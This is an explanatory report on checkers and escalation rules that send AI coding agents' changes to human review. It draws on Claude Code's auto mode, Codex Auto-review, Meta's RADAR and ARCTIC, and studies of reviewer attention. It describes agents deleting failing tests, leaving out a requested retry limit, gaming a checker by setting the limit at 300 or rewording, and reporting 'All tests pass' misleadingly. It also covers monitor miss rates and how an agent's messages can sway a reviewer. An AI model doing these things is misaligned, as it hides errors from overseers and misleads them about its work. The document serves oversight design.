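| What the checker reads | User's messages, agent's commands, standing project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, commands and their output |
| After a block | Agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way | Agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user |
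| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Codex counts blocked actions within a single turn (the agent's work on one user message) and interrupts the turn when the count reaches either limit. A user can approve one retry of a blocked action. The reviewing agent then reviews the request again and takes the approval into account, but it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

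The reviewing agent can check the output of earlier commands to see who owns a job, which Claude Code's checker can't do. It also reads the visible messages of the agent under review, though not its hidden reasoning, so a mistaken explanation could influence it. In the test by Yang and colleagues, it still missed most out-of-scope actions until the requests included explicit limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system's use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to a reviewing agent. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewing agent denied seven, and Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

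Those numbers measure how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To estimate how often the reviewing agent makes such mistakes, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on artificial examples of overeager behaviour, and it missed 9.7% of them. Anthropic's miss rate was higher, at 17%, but Anthropic used real cases, which may be harder to recognise than invented ones. Even if the two sets were equally hard, the difference could be due to chance, because 9.7% falls within the confidence interval for Anthropic's rate.

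OpenAI warns that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and evaluates only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. When too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary first. The default boundary already helps with the payment client because it blocks network access. An agent would have to request permission to test its retries on the live payment service, and the reviewing agent could compare that request with the author's instruction to send nothing there. Deleting the failing test wouldn't cross the boundary, so Codex, like Claude Code, would leave the deletion to whoever checks the finished change.

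## Choosing the threshold: false alarms, misses and reviewers' time

The right strictness for any of these checkers depends on how much time a review takes, how much harm a missed divergence causes and how often reviewers notice the problem when they look.

### The basic rule

Suppose a change has probability p of diverging from the author's intent. A review costs c, an uncaught divergence costs L, and a reviewer who receives a divergent change notices the problem with probability r. If the team lets the change through, its expected cost is pL. If it asks for a review, it pays c and still loses L whenever the change diverges and the reviewer overlooks it, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. The review is worth it when

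c + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > c / (rL)

Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and an uncaught divergence takes 10 hours (600 minutes) to find and repair. If reviewers notice 80% of the problems they receive, a change should go to review when its probability of divergence exceeds 20 / (0.8 × 600), or about 4%. The team should therefore review even a change that has a 95% chance of being fine.

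The formula also implies that fewer changes are worth reviewing when reviewers catch fewer problems. If they catch only 13.6%, as people did in an experiment described in the next section, the threshold rises to about 25%, because most reviews of divergent changes miss the problem. If an uncaught divergence loses the team less than about 2.5 hours, a 20-minute review at that catch rate is never worthwhile, even for a change that certainly diverges. A team that sees problems slipping past review should probably help reviewers notice more before sending them more changes.

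Rough estimates of c and L will do, since doubling either only doubles or halves the threshold. Some evidence on c comes from static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industrial study, reports that people took about 10 minutes to check a warning, or about 3 with a model's explanation. At 3 minutes, the threshold in the example would fall from 4% to 0.6%. But checking a warning is usually a narrower job than comparing a whole change with its purpose, and a convincing but wrong explanation could lower r as well as c. The estimate of c should also include the author's wait and the occasional good change that a reviewer rejects.

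The idea goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which deals with pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets out a version that assigns one loss to a wrong answer and another to declining, so the system should decline when the expected loss from answering is higher. Here, letting a change through counts as answering, and escalating it counts as declining. The two rules are the same when the reviewer is perfect (r = 1). Dividing by r allows for a reviewer who is sometimes wrong.

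### Two rules compared

As an invented example, suppose a team produces 1,000 changes a week, of which 20 diverge from the author's intent, and can choose between two settings of its checker.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent changes flagged | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Matching changes flagged | 98 of 980 (10%) | about 10 of 980 (1%) |
| Total flags | 114 | about 22 |
| Precision | 14% | 55% |
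| Review time at 20 minutes each | 38 hours | about 7 hours |

Rule A catches four more divergent changes than rule B, although rule B looks much better to anyone who has to read the flags. The extra catches take about 31 more hours of review, or 7.7 hours each. If reviewers notice every problem, rule A is the better choice when a miss is worse than 7.7 hours of extra review. If they notice only half, the same 31 hours yield two extra catches, and the threshold rises to about 15.4 hours.

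At 10 hours per miss, the choice therefore depends on the reviewers. These are the total weekly costs, counting both review time and uncaught divergence:

| | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers who notice half |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Rule B | 87 hours | 147 hours |
| Rule A | 78 hours | 158 hours |
| Review everything | 333 hours | 433 hours |

Moving from rule B to rule A adds about 92 flags, of which 4 are correct, so the precision of the additional flags is only 4.3%. The move is worthwhile only if that figure is above the threshold, c/(rL). Rule A's overall precision of 14% is the wrong figure to compare with the threshold because it includes the easy cases that either rule would catch.

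### Why precision falls when divergence is rare

If b is the base rate, d the share of divergent changes that the checker flags and f the share of matching changes that it flags, then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The same two rules give very different results at different base rates:

| Share of changes that diverge | Precision of rule A | Precision of rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 87% |
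| 2% | 14% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic account of this effect in software that detects computer break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because among 10,000 people the test detects about one patient and wrongly flags about 100 healthy people.

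Axelsson then imagines a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless records, only 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of the intrusion records, that share would fall to 58%. If it caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless records, the share would be about 2%. When the target is rare, the false-alarm rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does.

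Permission checkers have a similar problem because an agent may run hundreds of harmless commands for each one that oversteps. If one command in 1,000 overstepped, a checker with auto mode's published error rates would be right about one in six times it blocked a command.

The effect also changes how to read the studies of direct checking. Farrag calculates that, when the prompt asks for an explanation and a fix, 34.7% of rejected programs would be correct if 10% of all programs are faulty, and 12.1% if 30% are faulty. For the same models and prompt, the same arithmetic gives about 75% if only 2% are faulty.

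A checker can seem to get worse because the coding agent got better. If a new model cuts the base rate of divergent changes from 2% to 0.5%, rule B's precision falls from 55% to 23%, and developers may complain about the checker even though it hasn't changed. The team should raise the threshold, since the additional flags now catch fewer divergent changes.

The figures for unflagged changes, by contrast, make the checker look more useful than it is. Of the changes that rule B passes, 99.2% match their author's intent, but without a checker 98% of all changes would match.

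### How many false alarms developers tolerate

The cost formula treats r as fixed, but people who see many false alarms may stop looking carefully. Guo and Engler found in 2009 that the more false alarms an automated bug checker raised, the fewer of its reports developers examined (rank correlation of −0.49). Developers examined the lowest share of reports from the three checkers with the most false alarms.

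Frequent false alarms can reverse the comparison between the two rules. Suppose reviewers notice 80% of the problems they receive under rule B, but rule A's constant false alarms cut that to 40%. Reviewers would then catch 6.4 problems a week under rule A and 9.6 under rule B, even though rule A flags more divergent changes and requires five times as much review.

Google set explicit limits on false alarms from its own code-analysis tools. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes the platform that shows those tools' findings to developers. On this platform, a finding counts as an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses not to act on it, even if it is technically correct. Google allowed under 10% of these for findings shown in code review, and essentially none for checks that stop the code from building.

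*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) explains how the company enforced the limit. Developers could click "Not useful" on a finding, and if the rate of these clicks for an analyser rose above 10%, the Tricorder team switched it off until its authors improved it. An earlier tool had no such control, and Google dropped it from code review partly because developers no longer trusted it.

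About once a week, someone complained that one check had miscounted the values passed to a text-formatting function, but the check was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team rewrote the check's message to explain which formatting codes the function accepts. A correct flag that the developer doesn't understand wastes as much time and damages trust as much as a false alarm.

A 10% limit is far stricter than the cost formula, under which a change with a 4% chance of divergence was worth reviewing in the first example. The two are compatible because many of Google's findings concerned small matters such as style, where a miss does little harm, and the limit kept developers paying attention to every other finding. For code that charges customers' cards, insisting on 90% precision would mean ignoring many warnings that are worth a 20-minute review.

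*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from 31,073 pull request comments that were written by the AI tool CodeRabbit and received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. The comments date from 2023 to 2025, and the share accepted rose over that time. Only about 9% of the tool's comments on specific lines got a reply, so the true rejection rate could be quite different if developers are more likely to reply when they disagree.

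In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) seem to find developers much more receptive to AI tools' comments. Across 54,713 comments on public Python projects, developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But anyone can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that such rates record a workflow event and don't establish that anyone fixed the problem.

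The label is also unreliable for unresolved comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of such comments and found that developers had accepted the point in 114 of them. In another 112, the developer replied that the code was as intended. For example, one agent objected that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer answered that this was the desired behaviour. A checker with a good record of the author's intent might have avoided some of these false alarms, which is a reason to improve that record before adjusting the threshold.

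Neither study measures how many false alarms people will tolerate, but both suggest that developers keep using tools whose comments they often reject, at least when ignoring a comment takes only a few seconds. By March 2026, CodeRabbit had more than 200,000 installations. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the most common problem with AI review was incomplete comments rather than false alarms, and 54% said they met incomplete comments at least half the time.

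An escalation that holds up a merge interrupts people more than a comment does, so they will probably tolerate fewer false alarms from it. A team could use two thresholds, as Google does, with a low one for leaving a comment and a higher one for stopping the change.

Too many false alarms can lead people to abandon a reporting process altogether. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the software project curl permanently closed its reward programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

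### Several thresholds for different kinds of damage

Since L is in the formula, a single threshold for all code makes sense only if all mistakes cost about the same. With 20-minute reviews that catch 80% of problems, the thresholds would be:

| Cost of an uncaught divergence | Invented example | Review if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Wrong label in an internal tool | 42% |
| 10 hours | Fault in a monthly report | 4% |
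| 100 hours | Payment client that resends charges forever | 0.4% |

In the last row, the checker can save hardly any reviews. Rule A passes 886 changes a week, of which 4 diverge, so a change it passes still has a 0.45% chance of diverging, just above the threshold. For code like this, a person may as well review every change and use the checker's findings as a guide to where to look.

Meta sets different thresholds depending on who or what made the change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which merges some changes without waiting for a human reviewer. RADAR estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident in the live product and doesn't compare the change with anyone's intent, but choosing its threshold poses the same problem. By default, RADAR considers only the safest 5% of changes by people for merging this way. For AI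 sources without an established record, the limit in some parts of the company is the safest 20%, and for approved automated tasks, such as removing unused code, it is the safest 50%.

A task's record counts as well as its current score. An automated task qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected its changes. Two tasks could therefore produce identical code and be treated differently, which makes sense if their histories contain relevant information that the score doesn't include.

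Meta also relaxed one cut-off from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues report that developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as others, and that incidents were a fiftieth as common. These results are reassuring about the system as a whole, but they are weak evidence about the new cut-off because RADAR selects low-risk changes. Revert and incident rates for the changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the looser setting added, would be more useful, but the published figures don't separate them.

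### Separate thresholds for omissions and unrequested changes

Unrequested changes are quicker to check than omissions. An author can answer "did you want this test deleted?" in a minute or two, but checking that nothing is missing may require reading the whole change. If checking takes 2 minutes for an unrequested change and 20 for an omission, and the other numbers stay as before, the thresholds are 0.4% and 4% respectively.

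They also differ in how soon anyone would notice. An author who asked for a new button will see that it isn't there. Nobody is looking for a deleted test, so it can cause trouble for months. The missing retry limit is an omission, but like the deleted test it is hard to notice, because the client works normally until the network fails.

A low threshold for every unrequested edit would overwhelm the author, because agents make so many harmless ones. A team would therefore have to limit low thresholds to particular kinds of edit, such as deletions and changes to sensitive files. With ARCTIC, it would have to apply them to the itemised findings rather than the combined score.

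*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of static analysis warnings, recommends that static analysis tools have adjustable sensitivity and that their makers publish each rule's false-alarm rate. Users could then switch off a noisy rule that doesn't matter to them. A divergence checker could offer adjustable sensitivity and published false-alarm rates for each kind of finding, such as missing requirements, deleted tests and edits outside the agreed component.

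### A cheap check followed by a careful one

Another way to improve precision is to check the flagged changes again before a person sees them. Suppose a slower model re-examines rule A's 114 flags, keeps 90% of the correct ones and removes 80% of the false alarms. About 34 flags remain, of which 14.4 are correct on average, so precision is 42%, and this catches more divergent changes than rule B does. The slower model examines only 114 of the 1,000 changes.

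Like auto mode's second stage, this check dismisses some real problems. In the example, it saves about 27 hours of review but drops 1.6 correct flags. If reviewers catch every real problem sent to them, the check is worth having only if missing a real problem is less bad than spending about 17 more hours on review. A team could run the second check on ordinary changes and send flagged changes to payment code straight to a person.

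RADAR uses a longer sequence of checks. Fixed rules first exclude changes that always need a person, then the risk score excludes those above the cut-off, and then a language model reads the code. A change passes this last check only if the model puts every part of it in a category considered safe, such as documentation or added tests, and rates its confidence at 8 or more out of 10. A change that fails at any stage goes to human review. The language model comes last because it takes more computation than the other checks, and this order limits it to changes that have passed them.

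In this arrangement, each added stage makes automatic approval rarer, whereas the second check in the earlier example made escalation rarer. An extra model therefore makes a rule stricter if a change needs every model's approval to pass, and more lenient if it needs only one.

### When reviewers run out of time

The formula assumes that the team can always add another review for c. Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example have 10 hours a week for flagged changes, enough for 30 reviews. They can handle all 22 of rule B's flags, which include 12 divergent changes. If they review 30 of rule A's 114 flagged changes at random, about 4 will be divergent. The other 84 will either go through unread or join a queue that grows by 84 every week. If the reviewers try to review all 114, they will have about five minutes for each.

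Meta already has this problem with ordinary review. According to Adams and colleagues, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that in March 2026 the company HackerOne paused a programme that rewarded reports of security flaws, saying that AI had increased submissions beyond what people could assess.

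A team with limited time can rank the changes and review as many as it can from the top. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. One method, back-translation, had a model translate the English back into Pali for comparison with the original. Reviewing the 20% of passages with the worst scores would have found 67.1% of the major errors, and 23.2% of the passages reviewed would have contained one. A simpler score without back-translation would have found 71.0%. The researchers deliberately included many risky passages, so both scores would probably give weaker results on ordinary work. Still, a team should check that an elaborate score ranks its changes better than a simple one before adopting it.

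The ranking should use the expected saving per minute of review, rL × p / c, not the probability alone. If two changes take equally long to review, a change to the payment client with a 5% chance of diverging and a potential loss of 100 hours should come before a change to an internal label with a 40% chance and a potential loss of 1 hour.

With a fixed quota, reviewers read changes that aren't worth their time in a quiet week and miss serious problems in a bad one. It is better to treat the quota as a maximum and still require each change to pass the threshold for being worth a reviewer's time. The team also has to decide what happens to changes that pass the threshold after the quota is full. If they merge unreviewed, checking will be lax in every busy week, so at least those that could do serious damage should wait for review.

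Meta's RADAR also caps how many changes each automated task may merge in a day, at between 10 and 2,000 depending on the task's record. This limits how many changes a faulty task can merge before someone notices, though it doesn't give reviewers more time.

### Turning a score into a probability

The formula needs a probability, but most checkers don't produce one. An ARCTIC score of 60 indicates how far a change seems to have strayed, not a 60% chance that it has. RADAR's cut-offs are ranks, so if every agent at Meta began making riskier changes, half of the changes would still be ranked as the safest half. A model's confidence of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean much until someone has counted how often such verdicts are right.

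A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 30% of the changes it rates at 30% really diverge. To calibrate a checker, a team can have people label a sample of ordinary changes and work out the share that diverged in each range of scores. With ARCTIC's bands and invented results for 1,000 changes, it might get this:

| Score | Changes | Divergent | Share divergent |
|---|---|---|---|
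| 0–10 | 780 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 11–25 | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| 26–50 | 45 | 4 | 9% |
| 51–75 | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 76–100 | 7 | 5 | 71% |

With a threshold of 4%, the team should flag scores of 26 and above, which flags 70 changes, including 15 of the 20 divergent ones. With the 25% threshold for reviewers who catch only 13.6%, it should flag scores of 51 and above. A team that mistook the score for a percentage would flag everything above 4, probably including hundreds of good changes.

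The estimates are least certain near the cut-off, where the team needs them most. Four of the 45 changes with scores of 26–50 were divergent, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 21% by Wilson's formula, so the true share might be below the 4% threshold. Labelling more changes with scores near the cut-off would help, especially since ARCTIC often confuses its middle bands.

Calibration also goes out of date. If a better agent produced only a quarter as many divergent changes, about 2.4% of the changes in the 26–50 band might be divergent, and the band might no longer be worth reviewing. A team should therefore repeat the labelling when it changes the agent, the checker or the kind of work it delegates.

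*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. A team can skip the probabilities and try several cut-offs on its labelled changes, adding up the hours spent on review and lost to uncaught divergence for each. If a review takes 20 minutes, a miss loses 10 hours and reviewers notice 80% of problems, the total for the changes in the table would be 129 hours with a cut-off of 11, 103 hours with 26 and 120 hours with 51. Testing omissions and unrequested changes separately would give each its own cut-off.

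## Routing a flagged change and helping the reviewer judge it

A correct flag doesn't help if it goes to someone who can't act on it. An engineer who hasn't seen the request can't tell whether the author wanted a test deleted, and an agent that misread the request may misread it again.

### Five routes

| Route | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the agent | Missing work that the request clearly asks for | The agent may satisfy the checker and not the author |
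| Question to the author | Unclear requests, and additions the author may have wanted | Interrupts the author |
| Author's own review | Reversible changes with little divergence | The author may accept whatever the agent produced |
| Independent reviewer | Code where a mistake is serious, or that another team owns | The reviewer has to work out the intent |
| Block | Actions that nobody can undo | A false alarm stops good work |

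An omission can usually go back to the agent if the request is explicit. The payment client's author asked for a limit of three attempts, so the agent can add it without a human decision. The team should then run the checker again, because an agent can make a finding disappear without fixing the problem, for example by setting the limit at 300 or rewording the description. If the second attempt also fails, a person should take over.

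The reviewer needs to keep some distance from the agent. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that people reviewing AI-generated pull requests on GitHub often steer the agent instead of evaluating its work separately. Steering is a good way to get a missing limit added, but a reviewer who has directed the agent through ten rounds of corrections has become a kind of co-author, and someone else may judge the result better.

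The author should be asked whether they want an unrequested change. The agent can remove it if they don't, but even if they do, it may belong in a separate change that a reviewer can judge by itself. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, classified merged pull requests from early 2025 and found that 39.9% of those made with Claude Code had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of human-written ones. Many of these combined a feature or a fix with its tests, and there is no reason to separate those. If the addition affects another team's code, that team should see it too, even if the author wants it.

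An unclear request has to go to the author, because the agent would only guess again and an independent reviewer would guess with less information. In the payment case, someone has to ask the author whether "three attempts" includes the first one.

Blocking is for actions such as deleting data or publishing secrets. Claude Code's auto mode normally lets the user override a block, but Anthropic has added "hard denies", which the checker should never approve. For example, to send code or secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A finished change rarely needs such a strict block, because holding it back from the codebase already prevents most of the harm.

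### The author or a second reviewer

The author knows the intent best, and many authors already review their agents' work alone. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in their GitHub sample, while the corresponding share for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as independent.

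An escalation rule shouldn't treat what the author originally wanted and what they later accept as the same thing. An author who has watched the agent work for an hour may come to believe its result is what they wanted from the start. In Newman and colleagues' interviews, a reviewer described asking authors why they hadn't done something differently and hearing "AI just did this and I left it like that." Of the developers surveyed, 49% said they now more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. An author's confidence in a change isn't a reliable safeguard either. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more confident that it was secure.

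A second reviewer has to reconstruct the intent without having watched the agent work. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of this from 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. In these sources, practitioners often argue that AI-written code arrives without the reasoning a human author would have had, so reviewers work more slowly, catch less and lose motivation. The theory is based on what people say online, including companies selling review tools, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as claims to test.

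Newman and colleagues' survey supports only part of it. Of the developers surveyed, 56% agreed that they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. But more said that descriptions lacking needed context had become rarer (47%) than more common (20%), and they reported no clear change in how often missing reasoning held up a review. One possible explanation is that agents write fuller descriptions while the people submitting the changes understand the code less. A reviewer can then have a good description of a change but nobody who can answer questions about it.

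Reviewers may put a change aside if its description is vague. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests, and 64.9% said a vague, generic AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip the review. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would withhold approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers are self-reported, and the experiment with permission prompts described below suggests that people can be much less careful in practice.

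It therefore makes sense to ask the author first and pass the answer on to the reviewer. Newman and colleagues asked developers to pick the two most helpful practices they had used or seen. The most popular were expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them (27%) and giving reviewers more information about the author's intent (26%). These are opinions rather than measurements of what helps, but the two practices fit together well because the author settles what the change should do before the reviewer judges whether it does so safely.

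The author's review may be enough for most reversible changes. For the payment client, an engineer responsible for payments should also look at the code after the author has answered and the agent has corrected it.

### What happened when authors saw their drift scores

Meta's ARCTIC system sends changes to their authors first. If the drift score is low and a separate model finds no code that needs close attention, the author can confirm that the change is correct. The change then merges by a faster path or goes to a colleague for later review. If the score is high, the system shows the author the specific gaps before the change goes to other reviewers.

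Maddila and colleagues compared successive versions of the same change to find out whether seeing the score helps. They kept 193 pairs in which the earlier version scored above 25 and the intent stayed roughly the same. The later version scored 11.82 points lower on average.

Part of that fall was to be expected, because the scores contain errors. A group of changes chosen for high scores will include some that the model happened to rate too high, and those will tend to score lower next time even if nobody edits them. Suppose that every change deserves a 20 but the model gives half of them 30 and the other half 10, at random. Only the changes with a 30 qualify for the study. When the model scores them again, half get 30 and half get 10, so their average falls from 30 to 20 although the code is the same. This is regression to the mean. If the scores are equally spread out both times and errors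 are the only cause of movement, then

expected fall = (1 − ρ) × (average of the selected changes − average of all changes)

where ρ is the correlation between two scorings of the same changes. In the example, ρ is zero and the fall is 10 points.

Regression to the mean probably had a small effect at Meta. The two filters together removed only 54 of Maddila and colleagues' 247 pairs, so the selected changes can't have been very different from the rest. If the selected changes scored 50 on average and ρ was 0.8, regression to the mean would explain at most about 2 points of the 11.82-point fall. Much of the remaining fall may be ordinary progress, since an early version often lacks work the author is about to add.

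By the same numbers, at least 78% of the earlier versions in the sample scored above 25. Developers went on to revise these changes, so the share for finished changes is probably much lower. But a team that sent every early version scoring above 25 to a second reviewer would swamp that person with unfinished work. At that stage, the score is more useful to the author than to a reviewer.

The comparison between authors is better evidence on whether the score helps. The 94 pairs whose authors had seen it improved by 5.76 points more than the 99 whose authors hadn't, which implies average falls of about 15 and 9 points respectively. The published p-value is 0.026, but it comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, and a second test, using only the ranking of the changes, gave 0.063. A 95% confidence interval for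 the extra improvement runs from roughly zero to 11.5 points.

Factors other than chance could also explain the result. The authors who saw the score had chosen to use a new interface, and Maddila and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more engaged or have easier changes to fix. Their scores may also have started higher, leaving more room to fall. And because ARCTIC supplied both the feedback and the measure of success, authors could have learned to lower their scores without improving their changes. Ratings of the final versions by people who don't know which authors saw the score would help rule that out.

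The results for self-reviewed changes are also hard to interpret. Authors completed the self-review for 37% of eligible changes, and of the changes they confirmed, 76% merged by the faster path. Maddila and colleagues report no defects attributed to self-reviewed changes, but developers later reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes.

Maddila and colleagues consider the higher revert rate acceptable for an early version of the system. It could be due to chance, but they don't give the counts, and 0.33% could be one revert in 300 changes or ten in 3,000. Still, self-reviewed changes were supposed to have little divergence and no worrying code, so one would expect fewer reverts than usual, not twice as many. The absence of known defects is weak reassurance, because even with none in 300 changes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, and a defect may take longer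 to surface when no second person has looked for it.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Every route that ends in human review depends on the reviewer paying attention. According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans. This suggests that people push back when they have a whole approach to consider. But plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands do, and users may reject a plan just to ask for a small revision.

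To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the published totals:

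| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The first column matters most for an escalation rule. If auto mode had sent each command it blocked to a tester as an ordinary prompt, the testers would have approved 800 of the 937, undoing most of the checker's good work. A prompt that explained why the checker objected would probably do better, but the experiment didn't test one. In the second column, testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so they weren't much of a backup either.

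The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompts at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

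There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to code review. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. The published result gives no false-alarm rate for either side. Most importantly, a permission prompt interrupts other work and takes a second to dismiss, while a code reviewer has set aside time to look for problems.

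Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step themselves.

Despite these reservations, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on a long series of approve-or-deny prompts. Users also seem to dislike such prompts, since 62% had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a command. They may also turn off or silence an escalation rule that interrupts them too often.

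### Whether code reviewers become less careful

The best evidence from real code review comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025, with 11,429 reviews between them. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

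Yu and colleagues think that the reviewers had become used to approving agents' work. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't growing more lenient in general. The later pull requests weren't smaller either. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

Better code could also produce this pattern. The agents received updates during 2025, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues tested whether approval depended on the reviewer's experience or on the date, and found that experience mattered more. But for any one reviewer, experience and date increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out that reviewers were responding rationally to better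 code.

The study therefore doesn't prove that reviewers became careless, but fatigue probably affects them. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% agreed that review was more mentally draining than before AI-assisted coding, and 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% agreed that they had less patience and focus for review, and 19% disagreed.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by the same person. The drawback of rotation is that each new reviewer has to learn the code and its purpose. For the payment client, rotating among a few engineers who know the payment software would be better than rotating across the whole company. Taking a second look at long runs is less disruptive, but a long run is normal if most changes are good. A long run is more informative when the checker has flagged those changes, since we would expect some of them to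 be wrong.

### A notice for the payment client

The notice that accompanies a flagged change should let the reader check the problem quickly and make a specific decision. For the payment client, it might look like this:

> The change to the payment client differs from the request in two ways. M. Silva, who requested the change and will maintain it, wrote, "Resend charges that fail because the network drops. Give up after three attempts." First, the code doesn't limit the number of attempts (client.py, lines 42–48). In a trial where the network dropped the first ten requests, the client sent an eleventh. Second, the agent deleted a test (test_client.py, lines 88–97), which the request doesn't mention. The new code fails that test when it is restored. Whether resending a charge could bill a customer twice has not been checked. M. Silva needs to decide whether "three attempts" includes the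 first and confirm whether the test was meant to be deleted. After corrections, the payments reviewer will decide whether the change is safe to merge.

The request appears in the author's own words because a model's summary might leave out the limit. The agent's description, "All tests pass", doesn't appear. It is true but misleading, and practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sources warn that polished AI output can "lower the reviewer's guard".

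Each finding comes with lines to read and a result the reviewer can reproduce. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55.2% of respondents chose their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written change. The outage with ten dropped requests gives the reviewer such a case. A longer explanation could do harm. In the earlier experiment on postconditions, people who read an incomplete explanation were right less often than people who read none, and they felt more confident.

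Pointing the reviewer to a few lines also keeps the task small. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept suggested code revisions. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the results, the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while labelling a revision as human- or AI-written had no clear effect. A short list of places to look would therefore probably help more than a warning that an AI system wrote the payment code.

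Reviewers still need to see how those places fit into the whole change. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study with the toolmaker JetBrains, proposes showing a change at three levels, from an overview to individual files to short pieces of code. Of the practitioners who assessed the design, 63% expected it to reduce their effort, though this is not a measured reduction. The same order suits the notice, which starts with the request and links to the files and lines.

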